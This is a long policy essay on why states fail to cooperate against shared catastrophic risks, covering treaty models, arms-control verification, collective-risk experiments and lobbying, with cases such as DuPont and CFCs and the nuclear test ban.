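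A paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where q is its own effort and Q is the total effort of all ten. Each unit of total effort is worth w = 10 to every country, and c = 0.25 determines how fast a country's costs rise with its own effort. A country acting alone stops when another unit would cost it more than it would gain, at an effort of w/c = 40. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each member of a treaty with k members makes an effort of 40k.

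| Members | Effort of each member | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the model assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member and 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. The model does not determine which three countries sign, since each would rather be one of the seven outsiders.

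A treaty of all ten countries would collapse even though it is by far the best outcome. If one country left, the other nine would each reduce their effort from 400 to 360, and the country that left would lose 3,600 in protection. By reducing its own effort from 400 to 40, it would lose another 3,600 in protection but save 19,800. Overall, it would be 12,600 better off.

Raising the stakes does not attract more members. The kth country to join gains −(w²/2c)(k − 1)(k − 3), which is negative for every k above 3, whatever the values of w and c. Doubling w quadruples the world's potential gain from full cooperation, but the treaty still has three members. With a hundred countries instead of ten, those three would achieve about 0.1 per cent of the potential gain.

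The number three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, the FAO paper reports stable treaties with anything from no members to every country. Under all these assumptions, when many countries are involved, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do anyway. In one version, nearly every country may sign, but with many countries that happens only when cooperation would gain them very little.

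Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the threat of withholding future cooperation can sustain full cooperation between two states, but may not among three or more. The argument that patient states who deal with each other repeatedly can deter breaches this way assumes that they cannot renegotiate. Real governments renegotiate all the time, and after a breach they may do better by forgiving it than by carrying out a punishment that also hurts them. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the gains from it are largest, because large gains require stiff penalties, which are hard to make credible.

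These results apply when the parties' efforts add up, so they are a fair guide to a treaty on emissions or laboratory leaks but a poor guide to a ban that a single breach would ruin.

### Clauses that change the result

Some treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. Suppose the ten countries agree that their treaty will require all ten to join. Under this rule, a country that refuses expects 3,800 instead of 32,600, so it does better to sign and get 20,000. But if one country does refuse, the remaining nine could each get 16,600 by going ahead without it, so they would gain by rewriting the clause. In this example even two members do better than none, so a threat to abandon the whole treaty is never believable. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a minimum-participation clause. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) finds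 that the clause did little to change behaviour.

For a weakest-link ban, the same threat to let the ban lapse is believable, because once one state keeps researching, the others no longer have a reason to hold back. A clause that delays the ban until every capable state has joined also protects the early signatories, who give up nothing in the meantime, but it gives every capable state a veto.

Trade measures can work where efforts add up. Suppose treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and each country loses 1,500 for every trade link broken. A country would still gain 12,600 by leaving the full treaty, but it would lose 13,500 in trade with the other nine, so it stays. If there were only two members, a third country would be worse off joining them, since it would lose trade with the seven still outside. A country gains from joining only when at least seven others are already members.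 The sanction therefore turns membership into a stag hunt with a tipping point at eight members. This makes a minimum-participation clause useful, because a treaty that takes effect only at eight members spares the early joiners their losses.

The sanction also has to be credible. If nine countries cut off the tenth, each of the nine gains 3,400 if the tenth gives in and loses 1,500 if it doesn't. Barrett thinks the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals were credible mainly because they stopped production from moving to non-members, which the members wanted to prevent anyway. He doubts that broad trade penalties would work as well for climate change, where they might lack legitimacy and start a trade war.

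His reasoning suggests which sanctions might support a ban on research. Members could refuse to sell specialised equipment or materials to laboratories in a country outside the ban. Unlike a tariff on the country's steel, this would slow the dangerous work as well as punish the country, so members would have a reason to do it even if the country never gave way.

A penalty large enough to deter states from staying out of a treaty or leaving it is usually large enough to deter cheating too, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. Without such a penalty, a state that dislikes its obligations can lawfully give notice and leave, or insist on weak obligations before it signs. Barrett points out that even when every country has joined a treaty, free riding can persist because each does too little. He therefore wants states to join a treaty, comply with it and change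 their behaviour substantially as a result, all at once, but trying to improve one of these often weakens another.

### Would a large state gain by acting alone?

Free riding is a good explanation only if prevention costs a state more than it gets back. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that much prevention would be worth buying for the United States even if no other country contributed. Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

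Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of this benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the case does not depend on concern for foreigners or future generations.

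The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. It is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. On their cautious assumptions, the package would be worth its cost only if it reduced the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it does not rely on unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, reducing that chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost.

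Whether a country would act alone depends heavily on its size. By the same method, a country of 10 million people would get about $20 billion from the whole package and would not buy it alone. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive even for the United States, but well worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Free riding can explain why nobody buys the trillion-dollar measure, but not why a large state would fail to buy the cheaper package. Even the selfish countries in Barrett's model each make an effort of 40, because that much is worth it to them. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the United States is doing less than a selfish country should. The reason may be disagreement about the risk, a focus on the next election or the influence of vested interests. Or the package may be less effective than Shulman and Thornley believe, which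 would make the shortfall smaller.

Their argument supports vaccines and detection better than it supports bans. A state that halts its own risky experiments protects its citizens from leaks at its own laboratories, which may be reason enough to halt them. But if a laboratory abroad can still produce and publish the same result, a national ban gives little protection from the knowledge, however large the country is.

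### Inspection that reveals too much

Even states that would all gain from a ban need to know that the others are obeying it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that agreements often fail over inspection, because inspection strong enough to reassure one side may expose secrets that make the other side easier to attack.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The value that a deal saves the two of them, by avoiding an arms race or a war, is S. Secret arming costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. G is the gain from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The arming state will not cheat in secret if

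δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the value of cheating. The left side is the largest reward the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. If λ is 10 per cent and nobody is watching, that chance is 10 per cent, because only success would reveal the cheating. If τ is 50 per cent, the chance rises to 55 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest adequate level of detection the transparency requirement.

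The deal must also keep the inspected state secure. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn where its defences are. If they learn enough, the monitoring state may prefer attacking to keeping the deal, and the inspected state, foreseeing this, refuses to open the base. No deal is possible if reassuring one side takes more openness than is safe for the other. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however great the temptation to cheat.

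Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several of the most expensive arms races in history. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

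In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, a paper from an American think tank, Trachtenberg (2025) offers the rival explanation that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States understands it, and that these opposed aims make meaningful agreements impossible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, good monitoring would let even enemies reach a deal and save the cost of an arms race. States have also reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Still, a hostile rival is more likely to exploit what its inspectors see, so the two explanations are hard to separate in practice.

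The model may be too optimistic about research because it assumes that everyone learns immediately when secret arming succeeds. A state that created a dangerous pathogen could keep it hidden, and then only detection would reveal the breach.

### Which research bans could inspectors check?

Many dangerous technologies also have peaceful uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more of what the state wants to keep secret when the technology is widely used. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

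A study of 24 military technologies found that attempts to limit drones, cyber weapons and modern space weapons nearly all failed, as its theory predicts. Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell from civilian ones, but the technology has few uses, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Ships and aircraft are widely used, but military versions are easy to recognise, which allows limits with little or no inspection. The researchers coded the cases themselves. Only two technologies, each for a limited period, were both easy to recognise and narrow in use, so there is little evidence about this most favourable combination.

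Biotechnology looks unpromising by these standards. Its dangerous agents can be microscopic and have peaceful uses. Biological weapons work is a specialised military activity, but the industry that uses similar methods runs through much of the economy, and firms fear that inspectors would take their trade secrets. Restrictions on biological research can still differ in how hard they are to check. The table ranks some possible bans. The entry on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for bombs, follows Coe and Vaynman, and the others are inferences from the two theories.

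| What the ban covers | How visible a breach would be | What inspectors might expose | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a dangerous result | Public by its nature | Nothing | Easy, without inspectors |
| Producing fissile material | High: few, large, slow plants | Little outside the nuclear industry | Feasible with inspectors |
| Experiments that need a rare type of laboratory | Moderate: the building is visible, the experiment less so | Depends on who owns the laboratory | Possible with frequent access |
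| Experiments that any biotechnology laboratory could do | Low | Trade secrets across an industry | Very hard |
| Design work on ordinary computers | Almost none | Nearly everything | Hardest |

A ban therefore has a better chance if it targets a step that is large, slow and rare. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch the plants that make the fissile material, but turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. For a dangerous organism, the step to watch might be getting a scarce ingredient or machine, if one is needed. If not, inspectors have to look for the experiment itself.

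The wording of a ban also affects how hard it is to enforce. If a treaty bans a defined experiment whatever its purpose, inspectors don't have to judge intentions, but any medical benefit the work might have had is lost. Such a ban also leaves no room for small breaches. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb makes less difference. Where a single successful experiment could be catastrophic, zero is the only useful limit, even though it requires the most monitoring.

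Scientists who work for recognition have to publish, so a ban without inspectors could still catch most open research, though it would miss a secret state programme. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant sites. The states whose laboratories cause the most concern may therefore also have the most to lose from opening them to inspectors.

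Verification can also become harder as a technology matures. In the 1960s, when satellites had few uses, the superpowers agreed on some limits in space. An attempt to restrict anti-satellite weapons failed later, after the technology had spread through armies and economies. *The Manhattan Trap* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed but that superintelligence would be easier to control while no economy yet depends on it. Sometimes, though, verification becomes easier over time. An attempt to freeze ballistic missiles failed in 1964, partly because military and civilian rockets still looked too much alike, and limits became possible in the 1970s, when the two were easier to tell apart.

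## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

A stag hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the mathematics alone does not determine which one people will reach. Researchers have tried to find out by having groups of volunteers play games for real money in which they try to avoid a shared disaster. The payoffs are as artificial as those in the formal models, but real people make the choices. An experimenter can also run the same game with and without a rule, which is impossible with a historical treaty.

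### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design. Each group had six students, who started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund was spent on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing everything they had left, with ten groups playing at each level of risk.

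| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Groups that reached it | Each player keeps, if all pay €20 | Each player expects, if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The last two columns, derived from the rules, show that only the 90 per cent version is a lose-lose problem. At 10 per cent, players who cared only about money were right not to pay, because the expected loss was €4 and avoiding it cost €20. Their failure is therefore not evidence that people ignore small risks. A 1 per cent chance of a much larger loss could easily justify paying the same €20.

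The 90 per cent version is a stag hunt. A player who expects the other five to pay €20 each does best by paying €20 too, and one who expects them to pay nothing should keep the money. Half the groups still failed, mostly by a small margin, although success would have left each player with five times as much, on average, as if nobody had paid. They failed partly because any division of the €120 averts the disaster, so each player can pay little in the early rounds and hope that the others will make up the difference. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 per cent version, added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60, and found that these players divided the burden unfairly.

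Governments negotiate constantly, but the players in the 2008 experiment could not talk to each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. Determined free riders ignored the messages, but the messages helped cooperative players keep paying after their group had fallen behind.

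### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In the 2008 game, everyone knew that €120 was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett, the economist behind the standard treaty model, and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players do not know how much is enough. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten.

Each student had 20 poker chips to contribute or keep. Ten were worth €0.10 each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each of the ten students in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every student lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. If every student contributed all ten €0.10 chips and five €1 chips, each finished €12.50 up. If nobody contributed, each finished €4 down.

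With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. In another version, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided the disaster. In a third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Nine of ten groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the tenth faced a 93 per cent chance of it. Groups that knew neither the loss nor the threshold did about as badly. A computerised wheel then picked the thresholds, and all 20 groups that had not known theirs suffered the disaster.

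The reason is that an uncertain threshold makes it profitable to withhold a chip. If the threshold is 150 chips and the group is contributing exactly 150, withholding one expensive chip saves a player €0.95 (the €1 cost minus the €0.05 it would have earned) but causes a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is contributing all 200, withholding a chip still saves €0.95, but it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Every player is then tempted to hold back, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It is still a lose-lose problem, since each player would finish €10 up if all contributed everything.

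Pledges also became much less reliable. Groups facing the wide range pledged about 158 chips on average and contributed 77. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used proposals to get others to contribute more.

The same reasoning limits how uncertain the threshold can be before full cooperation stops being stable. If the threshold lies within a range R chips wide, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/R, which costs an average of €15/R. Full cooperation is stable only if this cost is at least €0.95, so R can be at most 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to the two thresholds from the earlier experiment.

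| Where the threshold lay | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicted. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. In the 140 to 160 version, no group had any chance, since the most generous one contributed only 139 chips. The result for the narrowest range is less certain. The difference between eight successes and four is not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

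Whether these results are bad news for restraint on dangerous technology depends on what is uncertain. If some amount of risky work is safe and nobody knows how much, each state can tell itself that one more project will hardly matter. This is the version of the game that players lost. If the doubt is about how bad the disaster would be, as is partly true of mirror life, the experiments are more encouraging, but only up to a point. Even the smallest possible loss in the 2012 experiment, €10, was well worth avoiding, and the players knew the disaster was real.

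In the formula, the tolerable range also grows in proportion to the loss. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would be stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, but Barrett and Dannenberg tested no loss that large. The threat of a catastrophe that would destroy a state might sustain cooperation despite great uncertainty about the threshold, provided the government believed the threat was real.

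A treaty can set a clear limit where no natural threshold exists, for instance by banning a class of experiments outright, so that everyone knows what compliance means. But a state that slightly exceeds a negotiated limit does not set off the disaster, whereas a player who drops below 150 chips does. Barrett and Dannenberg make this point about climate targets, arguing that only a threshold set by science would be credible. A negotiated limit therefore needs some other penalty to enforce it.

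### Better warnings and more expensive targets

If uncertainty about the threshold is the obstacle, better science might remove it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game and, partway through, gave groups a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Warnings that placed the threshold within 30 per cent of its expected value had no effect. Warnings accurate to within 10 per cent raised contributions and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster, but the improvement was not statistically reliable.

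A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In a 2026 manuscript, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this case with 750 people recruited online. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and each player started with 40 tokens worth £0.50 each. If the group missed its target, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens.

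When everyone knew the target, all 25 groups reached 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent of groups reached 150. Certainty about the threshold is therefore not always enough, and the payoffs may explain why. An equal share of the lower target costs 20 tokens and leaves a player with 20, compared with 4 if nobody pays. An equal share of the higher target costs 30 and leaves only 10. If players had to decide once and for all whether to pay an equal share, a one in nine chance that all the others would pay would justify paying towards the lower target, but the higher target would require a one in three chance. The more states must give up under a ban, the more they have to trust each other, even when they agree completely about the danger.

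Uncertainty about the threshold made the expensive target even harder to reach. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, 28 per cent of groups reached 150. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the true range was 135 to 165, or 145 to 155. They paid much more from then on, but only 28 and 36 per cent reached 150, no reliable improvement on the groups that had faced the 100 to 200 range from the start. By then they had little room to catch up. A group that had paid 60 tokens in the first five rounds needed 90 more and could pay at most 100.

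Hurlstone and colleagues doubt that science will provide such precise warnings in time, and they caution against reading their token amounts as degrees of global warming. Their result about timing probably applies more widely. A state that waits for proof that a technology is dangerous may get that proof only when little time remains to reach an agreement.

### Would groups vote for binding rules?

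In the treaty models, trade sanctions or a minimum number of members can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if the parties adopt such rules. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups vote on whether to play a prisoner's dilemma or a "tipping game", in which players did better by contributing once enough others did. The best outcome of the tipping game could be worse than that of the prisoner's dilemma, but the tipping game had an equilibrium that every player preferred to the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

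Many groups repeatedly chose the prisoner's dilemma. Groups that eventually switched to the tipping game did better than those that did not. In the working-paper version, Barrett and Dannenberg call the preference for the prisoner's dilemma mistaken, because voters were drawn to high payoffs they could not sustain. Diplomats may be making the same mistake when they prefer an ambitious treaty without enforcement to a modest one that members would obey. They may also have other reasons, such as wanting to be free to cheat.

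Voters were more willing to penalise free riders directly. In earlier experiments, players who could fine each other had often fined the most generous contributors, which wasted money and discouraged generosity. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, therefore let groups vote on who could be punished. No group allowed members to punish high contributors. Most eventually voted to allow punishment of low contributors, and contributions were high under that rule. A minority of groups never allowed any punishment. These groups could learn from several rounds of free riding and vote again, which may not be possible when a catastrophe is irreversible.

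The evidence on trade restrictions is mixed. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studied players who could make cooperation on trade conditional on contributions to a public good. Linking the two sometimes raised the players' welfare and sometimes lowered it, depending on how much they gained from trade compared with the public good. If a threat to stop trading fails, the group can end up with neither trade nor the public good. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) distinguishes players who link the issues on their own from players who do so through a binding agreement. Its theory predicts that separate decisions produce, at best, another coordination problem that the players may not solve.

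In experiments like these, the experimenter enforces the game's rules and participants cannot withdraw. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether people will adopt a rule, and what it changes once in force, than of whether sovereign states would obey it.

### From students to states

The most obvious difference is the stakes. In both of their threshold experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player a separate €20 so that nobody could end up losing their own money. A government facing a possible catastrophe has no such protection. Higher stakes might make it more careful about the disaster or more afraid of being the only one to hold back, and games played for such small sums cannot show which.

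Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to real negotiations. Governments agreed in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged emissions cuts too small to keep it there. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their players behaved the same way when the threshold was uncertain. However, expensive energy and industrial lobbying would also explain the weak pledges.

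The players in these games pay for protection, whereas a ban requires states to abstain from something. The wording alone may matter little, since Bolle and Spiller found no difference in behaviour between versions of another threshold experiment with positive and negative costs and benefits. Experiments on shared resources come closer to testing abstention. Each player takes what they want from a common pool of unknown size, and all get nothing if they take too much in total. According to the review in Barrett and Dannenberg, players who are less certain of the pool's size tend to overestimate it and take more. A state unsure how much risky research is safe might likewise overestimate the safe amount and do more.

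Abstaining also differs from paying in ways that rewording cannot change. In the games, a computer announces exactly what each player has paid, so inspectors are unnecessary and nobody can hide a missed payment. Other players can usually make up for a free rider by paying more, but they cannot make up for a violator of a weakest-link ban. The successful versions of the 2012 experiment suggest how much this matters. Only two of the 200 players who knew the threshold gave far less than they had pledged, but each caused disaster for a whole group.

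A free rider in these games saves money but wins nothing from the other players. In a technology race, by contrast, the winner gains a large advantage over its rivals, as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) stress in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their formal model, players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do not make the race safer, although such strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games. The collective-risk game is therefore a better guide to research that no state expects to profit from than to research that promises military power.

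*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models, rather than students, 1,535 short scenarios based on prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and other two-player games. In one, the model advises a defence minister who must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. Across all the scenarios, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together 39 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Both were given the same text, so a gap that wide mostly reflects how their developers trained them. Nothing was at stake for the models, and another language model had written the scenarios and their payoffs. The benchmark may help people decide which AI systems to trust with such choices, but it is no evidence about what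 a cabinet would do.

Most of the experiments also represent each party by a single person. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, modelled states a little more realistically by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Sauermann (2014) compared individuals with small groups that had to agree on a joint contribution to a public good. Groups that decided by majority vote contributed about as much as individuals, while groups that needed unanimity contributed significantly less. Under a unanimity rule, a single member who dislikes paying can limit the whole group's contribution, and in many countries ministries, parties or industries have a similar power to block.

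## How vested interests block prevention

A government can accept that an activity is dangerous, trust its rivals to give it up, and still fail to stop it at home. This can happen because the people who profit from the activity may have much more say over whether it continues than the people it endangers.

### Few winners and many losers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one, even in a democracy. In a large group, most of the people a law would help free ride, leaving others to campaign for it. In a small group, a single member may gain so much from winning that it would pay for the whole campaign alone, and members can easily see who isn't contributing.

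The harmony game from the worked example shows how this can hurt a country. The state gained 0.5 from a research programme and expected to lose 1 from the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose one unit is $10 billion and the country has 100 million people. Suppose also that the $5 billion benefit is split equally among five firms, whose owners and workers make up 2 per cent of the population and bear 2 per cent of the expected damage. The industry then expects a net gain of $4.8 billion, or $960 million per firm. The other 98 million people expect to lose $9.8 billion, or $100 each.

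A firm could spend $100 million on lobbying and still make a large profit if it won. A citizen who spent a few days opposing it would probably lose more than $100 worth of time and have almost no effect on the result. If the industry wins, the programme continues and the country loses $5 billion. The industry's own share of the damage is only $200 million, so it would want to continue even if the programme earned it just slightly more than that.

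Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they did so mainly by selling their members something other than lobbying and using the proceeds to pay for the lobbying. One of his examples was the American Medical Association, which offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits. But his theory does not easily explain why people also join campaigns out of conviction, with no hope of a personal return.

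### Bargaining abroad and at home

A treaty adds foreign governments to this contest. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with other governments and with the parties, ministries and interest groups whose consent it needs at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this consent the government's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

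In the example, a treaty that also stopped the rival's programme would be worth three times as much to the country as stopping alone, but it would barely change the industry's view.

| Change in expected payoff | Industry | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the country's own programme stops | −$4.8 billion | +$9.8 billion | +$5 billion |
| Both countries' programmes stop | −$4.6 billion | +$19.6 billion | +$15 billion |

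The industry can block a treaty with the support of only 34 of the 100 United States senators, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from "involuntary defection", in which it cannot get its promise approved at home. A rival may not be able to tell which has happened. In a stag hunt, one country's domestic lobby can therefore cause both countries to go ahead. Negotiators can also exaggerate domestic opposition to get better terms, so foreign governments have some reason to doubt them even when the opposition is real.

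### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the American company that sold about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science. A spokesman said that the industries concerned contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby group to oppose them.

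In September 1986, DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs. It still opposed a rapid phase-out, and in early March 1988 its chairman said that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, concludes that a change of management does not explain the company's earlier shifts, because the same people had been in charge.

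DuPont attributed the decision to science. An international panel had just reported that ozone was already falling over populated areas, and DuPont's managers accepted their scientists' advice within a week. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives more weight to profit and to the fear of American regulation. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, so only governments could create the market. DuPont also had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. In the 1970s a dozen states had considered bills on CFCs, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of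 the world market because of the federal ban on CFCs in aerosols, while European firms kept selling. By 1986, DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international agreement would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

The role of substitutes is the most disputed part of this history. Dialogue Earth concludes that technology made political action possible, because DuPont had identified the leading alternative by 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that political action came first. DuPont and its competitors stopped researching alternatives when the threat of regulation receded around 1980, and resumed when the threat returned. The advances that proved the substitutes workable came after governments agreed to halve CFCs in the 1987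 Montreal Protocol.

Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. His description fits an article that Maxwell co-wrote. The 1997 paper makes the weaker claim that European producers suspected a breakthrough and, like Parson, says the early candidates were too costly or too toxic to sell.

A patent on a possible substitute is therefore compatible with Parson's account. DuPont knew in 1980 what might replace CFCs and dropped the work anyway, so the existence of candidates cannot by itself explain the change in 1986. It took the threat of regulation to make them worth developing. Scientific evidence helps explain the timing, especially in 1988, and it also made the threat believable. If governments had waited for the industry to prove its substitutes before threatening regulation, they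 might have waited a long time.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of buying DuPont's replacement.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

A nuclear test ban threatened American weapons designers because testing justified much of their laboratories' work and budgets, and they had nothing to replace it with. For decades, the laboratories' directors argued that without test explosions they could not be sure warheads would work. Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos in the 1970s, later claimed that he and the director of the Livermore laboratory had talked President Carter out of seeking a complete test ban.

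Other experts disagreed at the time. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, wrote to Carter in 1978 with the physicists Richard Garwin and Carson Mark. They told him that inspecting warheads and remaking worn parts to the original design could keep the weapons reliable without tests.

When President Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, he made American participation conditional on a stockpile stewardship programme, which would use computer simulations, experiments and inspections to judge whether warheads still worked. The administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it for a decade, and Livermore received the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that eventually cost about $3.5 billion. The laboratories kept their staff and gained new equipment in return for giving up tests.

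The programme addressed the directors' technical objection, but it may also have been meant to buy their support. It is impossible to tell from the spending which purpose mattered more, because both required money for the same laboratories. In the following decades, the directors repeatedly advised that the United States did not need to resume explosive testing to keep its weapons safe and reliable. This advice fits the prediction Bradbury and his colleagues had made, although the directors had tools that did not exist in 1978.

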